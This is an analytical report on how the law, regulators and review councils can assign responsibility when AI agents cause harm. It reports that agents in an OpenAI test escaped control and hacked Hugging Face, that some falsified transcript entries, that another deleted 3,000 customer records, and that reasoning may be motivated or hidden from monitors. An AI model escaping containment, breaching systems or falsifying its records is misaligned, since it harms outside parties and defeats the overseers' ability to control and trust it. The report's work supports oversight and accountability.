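If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious law to use in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. In an ordinary hack, the person who decides to break in either does it or tells someone else to. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents decided to break in during a test that OpenAI's staff had chosen to run. The staff did not intend to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the law does not treat an agent as a person whose intention could count.

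The Act punishes reckless damage in some cases, but only after an intentional break-in. Prosecutors therefore need to prove more than that a company ran a dangerous test without caring about the result. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others. That is a reasonable summary of the federal hacking law, but too broad for the law as a whole, since a company can still be liable for negligence.

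The CFAA fits better when a company intends its agent to access a site without the owner's permission. Perplexity's intent was clear because the AI company had built its Comet browser to shop on Amazon's site for customers, and Amazon had told it to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon would probably win under both the CFAA and California's equivalent, because customers had given the agent permission but Amazon had not. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

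The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is testing whether the California law covers a break-in that no one instructed. It sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, alleging that the company "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

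AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST still has to prove what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this, since staff noticed forbidden internet access in May and traced an alert to the agents' message board in June. But staff could know that agents had escaped without knowing that they would break into a particular company, so the judge may have to decide how much knowledge is enough.

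The knowledge was also scattered across several teams. In a 1987 banking case, *United States v. Bank of New England*, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. Other courts have been reluctant to do the same. Combining knowledge this way would prevent a company from avoiding liability by keeping its teams ignorant of one another's warnings, but it might also make the company liable for a danger that no one inside it had understood.

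Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). A simple version of such a law would punish careful developers as harshly as careless ones. Congress could avoid that by criminalizing only tests run in reckless disregard of the risk that agents would break into other people's systems.

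Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the House Oversight Committee in December 2026 that existing law could determine who is responsible. He said that people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care. His argument supports civil negligence claims much more than prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

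### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, choosing claims that do not require proof of an intention to hack. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta wants an injunction, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

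According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each of the two defendants would owe only $200,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, but the injunction probably matters more to OpenAI because it could change how the company runs its tests.

Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A council would frame a finding of responsibility in similar terms. OpenAI was sued even though the breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

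The case also shows that evidence can be hard to get even with legal powers. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) recounts the complaint's allegation that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had commissioned an independent report and engaged constructively with the office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

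Both descriptions may be partly right. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts under terms that let OpenAI control what became public, and METR had no power to punish the company. A company's lawyers would naturally share less with an official who was preparing to sue. If so, the official initially received less from OpenAI than METR did, despite having more power over it. That could change as the case proceeds, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing.

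### Choosing between a panel, a regulator and a court

| | Standing panel | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The Oversight Board has 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases | The AI Office was still gathering information three months after the breach | Moffatt waited about 15 months for a small claim; large cases can take years |
| Expertise | Can choose members for their knowledge of agents | Permanent technical staff, but few of them | Judges are generalists who rely on each side's experts |
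| Powers | Only those the company has accepted | Can demand evidence and impose fines, but rarely compensates victims | Can compel evidence, award damages and forbid conduct |
| Protection of the accused | Depends on the panel's own rules, usually with no appeal | The EU must hear the company before fining it, and a court can review the fine | Public rules of evidence, a right to answer and a right of appeal |

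A panel's speed matters most while an agent or test is still running and someone has to decide whether it may continue, and less months later, when the harm is done and the parties disagree about money. When an outsider is seriously injured, the power to compel a company matters more than speed, because a company that expects to lose has little reason to accept a panel's authority. A regulator or court can act without the company's agreement.

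Regulators and courts can also work together. If the AI Office found that OpenAI had broken its duty to reduce risks, Hugging Face's lawyers could use the finding to argue that OpenAI had been careless, without reconstructing the whole test themselves. A court would still have to decide how much to award. This division of labor makes better use of a small technical staff than asking every judge to learn how agents work.

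The protections in the table mostly belong to the company. OpenAI can appeal against a fine or a judgment, but the staff who advised against stopping the test on 27 June are not defendants in California's suit. OpenAI's lawyers represent OpenAI, and might find it useful to argue that sound rules existed and a few people misjudged the situation. A court could accept that argument without ruling on those employees, who would have no right to answer it. A panel could avoid this by treating anyone it might criticise as a party to the case.

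## Can a council establish what an agent did and why?

Company councils, investigators, panels and courts all need to know what an agent did before they can judge anyone. An agent leaves a much fuller written trail than a human employee, so a council can usually reconstruct its actions if someone kept the records. It is harder to establish why the agent acted as it did, or which human decisions changed the outcome.

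### The records a review needs

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's objectives, permissions and settings when it starts. While it works, the system would record its tool use, intermediate results and reasoning, along with every human approval or override. They illustrate the scheme with an email agent but have not tested it. Still, their list covers most of what a council would want, and every item on it has gaps:

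| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's actions in order, with the reasoning it wrote down | Whether that reasoning drove the actions |
| Tool logs | What a database, mail server or other tool received and did | What the agent was trying to achieve |
| Permission history | What the agent could do, and who allowed it | What it did |
| Model version and settings | Which model to rerun | How training produced the behaviour |
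| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and other inputs | What the agent read, including any malicious command on a web page | How much weight the agent gave to each instruction |
| Human approvals | Who let the agent go ahead, and when | Whether that person understood the request |

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) points out that security teams know what an agent is allowed to do but may be unable to prove what it did. The furniture retailer's permission history would show that the operations manager gave the agent full access, but only the database's own log would reliably show which 3,000 records the agent deleted.

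Tool logs are also harder for an agent to change. Since METR found falsified entries in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, a council should compare any transcript with records that the agent could not edit. If a deletion is recorded as failed in the transcript but successful in the database log, the council should rely on the database log.

Ordinary logs often leave out what the agent read. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that a company can log everything and still not know what the model saw, why it picked a tool or whose authority it was using. The guide recommends recording this in the software around the model, because every input and tool call passes through it. If a deployer relies on the model provider's copy instead, that copy may already have been deleted. Darinor says OpenAI's API retains data for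 30 days by default, and some customers' terms allow no retention. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a deployer that was equally slow could find that the provider's records were gone.

A set of records can also look complete when it isn't. After Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests, the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three incidents. In September 2026 it disclosed a fourth, which it found only when it examined sessions the review had left out. Raftari (2026) concludes in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". A council that finds no further incidents should therefore state how many sessions existed, how many it searched, and how often its search detects cases it already knows about.

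Raftari ranks evidence in three levels. The highest is first-hand accounts, such as technical reports, from companies, regulators and standards bodies. Reputable news reports come second. Unverified summaries, including those written by AI systems, come last and can raise questions but not establish facts. This ranking is a sensible guard against hearsay, but it puts a company's account of its own conduct in the top level. OpenAI's staff know better than anyone why they let the test continue on 27 June, but they have the most to lose from a frank answer. A council has to consider what a source stands to lose as well as how close it was to the event.

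Outsiders with no access to company records have much less evidence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents. It relied on a single media article for each entry and did not verify that the remedies reported there had happened. Press coverage can help a panel choose which cases to open, but it is a poor basis for deciding them.

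### What an agent's written reasoning is worth

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can omit reasons that influenced the action and include others that had little effect on it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

One of the Anthropic incidents shows how ambiguous this evidence can be. By Raftari's account, a fictional target in a test shared its name with a real organisation, and the model treated real infrastructure it came across as part of the exercise. Read literally, that is an honest mistake. However, Anthropic later listed motivated reasoning among the underlying problems in its incidents, which suggests that a model may settle on whatever interpretation lets it continue. The same transcript could therefore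 fit either an honest mistake or motivated reasoning.

A council can test an agent's written reasoning against its actions. If the agent attacked because it believed the target was fake, it should stop once the evidence shows that the target is real. One of Anthropic's research models did stop when it recognised this. An agent that continues probably had some other reason for attacking.

The agent's motive matters more for judging the developer than for judging the deployer's staff. The retailer's operations manager broke the rule on permissions whether the agent misread the records or was hiding an earlier error. But a developer that had seen its model hide errors before release would bear much more responsibility than one that had seen only occasional mistakes in matching records.

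### What the federal guidance expects companies to keep

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 comes closest to an official American standard for this evidence. It is voluntary and mainly covers organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may apply to deployers too. It sets out ten practices, from preparation to public reporting, and the fifth is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence".

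In Hoefer's summary, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs, stored so that an agent cannot quietly rewrite them. They should then do a root-cause analysis, working back from the harmful act to the conditions that allowed it. They should record the findings in an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before the agents resume work.

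The agencies count only uninstructed actions as control incidents, so a council has to rule out a malicious command from outside. To do that, it needs to see everything the agent read as well as everything it did. The policies that the agent compromised can be implicit, so the council also needs evidence of what staff took for granted before the incident. Without that evidence, an operator could invent a policy afterwards.

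A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies contrast it with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident the AI system is the source, and one event can be both. A council should use the guidance's definition rather than the looser one in the agency's press release (NSA, 2026), which describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. An agent that only switched off its own monitor for an hour would meet the guidance's definition but might not meet the press release's.

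How much of the guidance applies may depend on an incident's severity, but the agencies list severity scores as future work. For now, a company largely decides for itself whether its incident is serious enough for all of the guidance to apply.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, step or human decision caused a failure. Most research on automating it covers only agents and steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the best-known benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). They call an error decisive if correcting it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have made the task succeed. If several errors meet this test, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

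Three experts wrote the answer key by reading the logs. This took them about 84 hours in all, or just under half an hour per failure, and they were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The models were best at finding the agent at fault when shown the whole log at once, and were right 53.5% of the time. They were best at finding the step when they went through the log one step at a time, and were right 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%, averaged over the same tests. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero.

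The methods were often wrong about individual failures, but all of them correctly identified which agent in one system made the decisive error most often. A company could use such a tool to find the agent that causes most of its minor incidents, but a council should not rely on it to decide a single case.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have also designed better methods. In June, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) introduced a lightweight method that identified the step more accurately than methods using language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the best accuracy in identifying the step on both parts of Who&When. Its method, EMFA, tracks how an error spreads from one step to the next and remained fairly accurate on long logs. But every method in the comparison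 was still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a failure attribution tool can identify the right agent but the wrong action. A council that doesn't know when an agent went wrong will struggle to work out which human decision let it happen.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable answers. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. Real incidents are rarely so clear-cut, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of the benchmark's cases have several acceptable answers.

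Many tools have to trace a failure to a single cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to find the "SINGLE critical step" and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. This helps an engineer decide where to start fixing things, but it would be a bad rule for assigning responsibility, because the person who made the first mistake is not necessarily the one most at fault.

These tools also label agents "responsible", and they search only the agents' logs. The operations manager's decision to grant full access is not in the retailer's transcript, so even a perfect tool would identify the step where the agent matched records by surname and postcode.

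### Finding causes by replay

A transcript can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that much of the field blurs this difference. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but it has a model reason about what would have happened instead of running the corrected version.

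*ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a way to run it:

1. Restore the situation just before the suspect action by repeating every recorded action, and check that each result matches the original exactly.
2. Replace the suspect action with a different one and let the same agent continue on its own.
3. Do this five times, then compare the results with five "placebo" runs that repeat the original action.

The placebo runs are necessary because an agent that failed once might succeed the next time with no change. Without a comparison, the investigators would credit their correction for that success.

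Investigators also have to choose what to change. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that contributed most to it. At the retailer, the failure became visible with the delete command, but the agent had already decided which records were duplicates. Rerunning the whole task would be a poor way to separate the effects of these two steps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that full reruns are expensive and hard to interpret, since later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps everything up to the decision fixed and changes only what the model can see at that point.

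Researchers mostly use replay to test an agent's steps, but a council could also use it to test human decisions. The council would restore the saved state, change a permission or a safeguard, and run the agent again.

### A worked example with two human decisions

Suppose that the furniture retailer's software included an alert that would hold any bulk change to customer records until a member of staff approved it, but the IT lead had never switched it on. The operations manager had given the agent full access. Investigators restore a copy of the database from that evening and run the same agent on the same task 200 times under each of four conditions. A run fails if it destroys the record of any customer with an open order. The figures are invented:

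| Agent's permission | Alert | Failures in 200 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Off (as on the night) | 120 | 60% |
| Full access | On | 30 | 15% |
| Flagging only | Off | 20 | 10% |
| Flagging only | On | 10 | 5% |

Some runs fail even with the alert on because the agent deletes records in small batches. Others fail with the narrower permission because the agent overwrites records while flagging them.

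Restricting the permission cuts the failures from 120 to 20, so about 100 depended on the manager's decision. Switching on the alert cuts them to 30, so about 90 depended on the IT lead's. These add up to 190, but there were only 120 failures, so at least about 70 must have depended on both decisions. In those runs, either person could have prevented the loss by deciding differently. The manager can truthfully say that the alert would have stopped the deletion, and the IT lead can truthfully say that the agent should never have had full access, but neither statement clears the person who makes it.

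*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles causes that interact by estimating Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Here, full access raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points when the alert is on and by 50 when it is off, for an average of 30. The missing alert adds 5 points under the narrower permission and 45 under full access, for an average of 25. The two averages add up to 55 points, the whole rise from 5% to 60%.

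These shares measure how much each decision added to the risk, not how much blame each person deserves. The manager broke a company rule, but the IT lead may never have heard of the alert. A council still has to ask what each of them should have done.

The number of runs matters too. With 200 runs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance cannot explain a fall to 10% or 15%. But chance could explain the difference between 10% and 15%, so the council couldn't say which decision mattered more. Five runs would be far too few to settle a case, because three failures in five would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

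### When investigators cannot replay the incident

The retailer's case is easy to replay because the investigators have the model and a copy of the database. METR could not rerun the main model from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A later model would be a poor substitute because it might behave differently. GovAI proposes that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve, but this would help here only if the rules covered the models themselves.

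The agent's surroundings can be just as hard to restore. *ReplayRCA* relies on a deterministic environment, in which the same actions always produce the same results. The Hugging Face agents attacked live servers and reacted to one another's messages. Investigators could build a simplified copy, but they should first run it without changing anything. If the agents rarely attack in the copy, it probably lacks something that mattered.

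A replay could also cause a new incident. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to test their own defences with agents only where an agent that strayed outside its task could not harm critical systems. Investigators need to be at least as careful when they rerun an agent that has already escaped.

Even when all the records survive, people may not have time to read them. At the pace of the Who&When experts, one person would have needed about 600 hours to read METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts, and many were much longer than anything in that benchmark. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. A council in the same position could have people read a random sample of the transcripts to estimate the agents' error rate. Before the council makes a finding against a named person, one of its members should read the original passages behind it.

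Replay also helps little with decisions that depend on what people would have done. The retailer's alert is easy to test because it holds the change automatically. If it only sent an email, the investigators would have to guess how soon someone would have read it. Likewise, reruns cannot establish whether OpenAI's on-call staff would have stopped the test on 27 June if someone had told them what colleagues saw in May. A council would have to ask them, and they would answer knowing how the test ended.

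## Do reviewers judge responsibility fairly and consistently?

A council that questioned OpenAI's staff about 27 June would know how the test ended, which would make it hard to judge what the staff should have expected. Psychologists have measured this difficulty since the 1970s, and medical researchers have measured how often expert reviewers agree on the same case. Little of this evidence concerns AI agents, but the judgements are similar.

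### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes some of the first experiments on it. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. For some students, the account left out the result, while for others it ended with a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. The students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

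Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts in the account the students thought important. Students who believed the British had won found it more relevant that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Similarly, OpenAI's first sighting of the agents' message board in May looks like an obvious warning now, but may have looked like a curiosity at the time.

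Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, not a significant improvement. Making people argue for other outcomes seems to work better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Among those who were told, fewer showed the bias if they first had to write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right.

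FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect is less certain than the original figures suggest. But the successful study, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to set aside an outcome they already know, which is the one most like a council's task.

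### Outcome bias

People also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly how risky it was. This is called outcome bias and, unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't depend on misjudging the odds.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

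Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the twenty-student experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. A council member who believes in judging only the decision may still be influenced by its outcome.

An outcome can sometimes be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that reviewers often don't know what the decision-maker knew, and a disaster is then some reason to suspect a bad decision. But the more a council learns about the information OpenAI's responders had on 27 June, the less it can infer from the later breach about the quality of their advice. The breach still matters for deciding what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

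### Identical care and a worse injury

Knowing the outcome can also bias experts judging their own field. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) recruited 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary.

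The researchers randomly divided the versions into two sets, so each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of what a reasonable and prudent anaesthetist would do.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. For example, if 60 of 100 reviewers would have approved of the care after a temporary injury, about 29 would have approved of the same care after a permanent one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases.

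The reviewers worked alone from written cases, so a council that questions witnesses might do better. But they applied much the same standard that courts use for negligence, and the shift was large enough to alarm anyone whose career depends on such a review.

The natural remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. Caplan and colleagues had no group that judged the cases without an outcome, so their study can't show how well this would work, but Fischhoff's students who didn't know the result couldn't be swayed by it. Hiding the Hugging Face breach from security engineers would be almost impossible, but a council could remove the names from the alert of 27 June, mix it with alerts that led to no incident, and ask engineers at other companies which tests they would have stopped. Some would still recognise the case. The method would work better for the many incidents that never reach the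 news. It would also give the council data for the substitution test of whether a colleague would have done the same.

### How often reviewers agree

Even without bias, a verdict is unfair if it depends on who hears the case. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested this at a Dutch university hospital where a standing committee of specialists reviews the records of patients who died. The researchers gave the committee 50 of its old cases, without its earlier conclusions, and compared the two sets of answers.

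The committee first had to say whether an adverse event had occurred, meaning that care, or a lack of it, had caused unintended harm. It gave the same answer both times in 41 of the 50 cases, or 82%. That sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

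kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The committee found adverse events in 25 of the cases the first time and 28 the second. Its two sets of answers matched 82% of the time, and random answers in those proportions would match 50% of the time, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

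The hospital's committee was mostly consistent about whether care had caused harm, but much less so about whether an adverse event could have been prevented. On preventability, it repeated its earlier answer 65% of the time, compared with 49% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.32. With so few cases, the true kappa could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.65. This is worrying for a council because judging preventability is close to judging whether someone could have acted differently.

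Other studies have found similar disagreement:

- In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, pairs of anaesthetists judged the care in 103 malpractice claims. They agreed on 62% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.37.
- *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) compared 7,533 pairs of reviews of hospital records in New York State. The two doctors disagreed completely about whether an adverse event had occurred in 12.9% of cases, and both found one in only 10%.
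- The same New York study found that some doctors saw at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 10% of records and others in 44%, after allowing for differences in the records they had read.

Agreement can also be misleading. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, a researcher on the anaesthetists' study. Reviewers agreed more about patients with permanent injuries than about those with temporary ones, but this could be because a terrible outcome inclined them all to condemn the care. The members of a unanimous council may likewise all have been swayed by the incident's outcome.

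### More reviewers, clearer standards

Adding reviewers helps because their individual errors tend to cancel out. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) calculated how many reviewers would be needed for reliable ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases. For a single doctor judging whether a death was preventable, it was about 0.25, so three quarters of the variation was noise.

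If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* independent reviewers has reliability *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.25, three reviewers reach 0.50, five reach about 0.63 and 12 reach 0.80, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about one death. A panel of five, like those at Meta's Oversight Board, would fall well short of 0.80 if its members were no more consistent than these doctors. A council could hardly seat 12 members for every case, but it might do so when its decision could end someone's career.

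The formula works only if the reviewers reach their views separately. In an American study, pairs of doctors discussed whether medical care had caused a patient's condition. Discussion raised agreement within each pair from 0.46 to 0.71, but agreement between different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. A council that discusses a case before voting can therefore seem much more certain than it should.

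Training is a common remedy for inconsistent reviews. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* lists measures that earlier research found to improve reliability, including experienced reviewers, a day's training, written guidance and a structured form. But the doctors studied by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also trained with sample cases and used a structured form, and their reliability was still low.

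Clear standards may help more. Klein and colleagues suspect that their committee wavered because nobody had properly defined "preventable", and Cheney concluded that reviewers needed written guidelines for good practice. Neither tested the idea, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a council should put the most trust in findings based on written rules. Reviewers of the furniture retailer's case would probably agree that the operations manager broke the written rule against letting agents delete records. They would be more likely to disagree about the IT lead, who never switched on an alert that no rule required.

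### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers also have to divide responsibility between the people involved, and the person closest to the machine is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it.

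*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of how pilots come to be blamed for aviation accidents. An accident may arise from the way a pilot and an autopilot interact, but no certification covers that interaction. If the autopilot met its certification requirements, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. The paper describes the same pattern when a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice takes the blame. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports finding this pattern in the documentation of software projects that use agents.

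The best-known case involving a self-driving car is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's test cars hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, who was at the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was that she failed to do so because her phone had distracted her.

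But the NTSB also faulted Uber. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that could have shown operators looking at their phones. The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and blamed them on an inadequate safety culture.

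In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber had made the task harder by having her do it alone. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least say over how Uber ran its tests.

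### Who people blame when an agent causes harm

In Tempe, both the human and the machine made mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had participants read about fatal crashes involving cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

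This doesn't mean that people always favour machines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, note that another study found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. For agents, much seems to depend on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user whose AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. They varied how much the user had decided, and about 160 participants rated the blame from 0 to 100:

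| What the user decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| To make money; the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| Nothing; the AI chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

The middle row resembles many agent incidents, such as the hacked fitness class booking. Here the AI gets most of the blame, the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But participants rated each party separately and nobody had to pay, so blaming the AI had no consequences for anyone.

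Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people place on an AI when it has to go to someone who can pay. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a data loss and a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

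Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. Even a small shift of blame to the victim can be costly. Under contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars compensation, so a victim with a $100,000 loss gets nothing if the jury assigns them 1% of the fault.

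Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so the victim could collect the full amount owed from either. This would help when blame moves from a rich company to a user with no money, but not when it moves to the victim. Their experiment also can't show whether jurors would be fairer to victims if they never had the option of blaming the AI.

A simpler remedy may be to show reviewers everyone involved, so that they judge the person closest to the incident more fairly. In Carro and Lagnado's other experiments, when the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of one. Their view of the AI's role did not change. However, participants were judging causes in a short story, not making findings as a council.

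### Why a single culprit is usually the wrong answer

Real incidents usually have several causes. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents from 2023 to July 2026 and sorts their causes into four layers: the individual agent and its controls, the interaction between agents, human oversight, and the operation of the whole system, including monitoring and the means to undo changes. The failures involved an average of 2.6 layers, and 51 of them (82%) involved more than one.

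The study also shows how the rule for choosing a primary cause can determine the result. Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure a primary layer, defined as the first one that could have stopped it. This put 52 of the failures (84%) in the individual agent's layer, largely because better controls on a single agent could have prevented almost any failure. Yet 36 of those 52 also involved a problem with human oversight, and 43 involved a problem with operations. A reviewer who looked only at the primary layer would have missed most of these oversight and operations problems.

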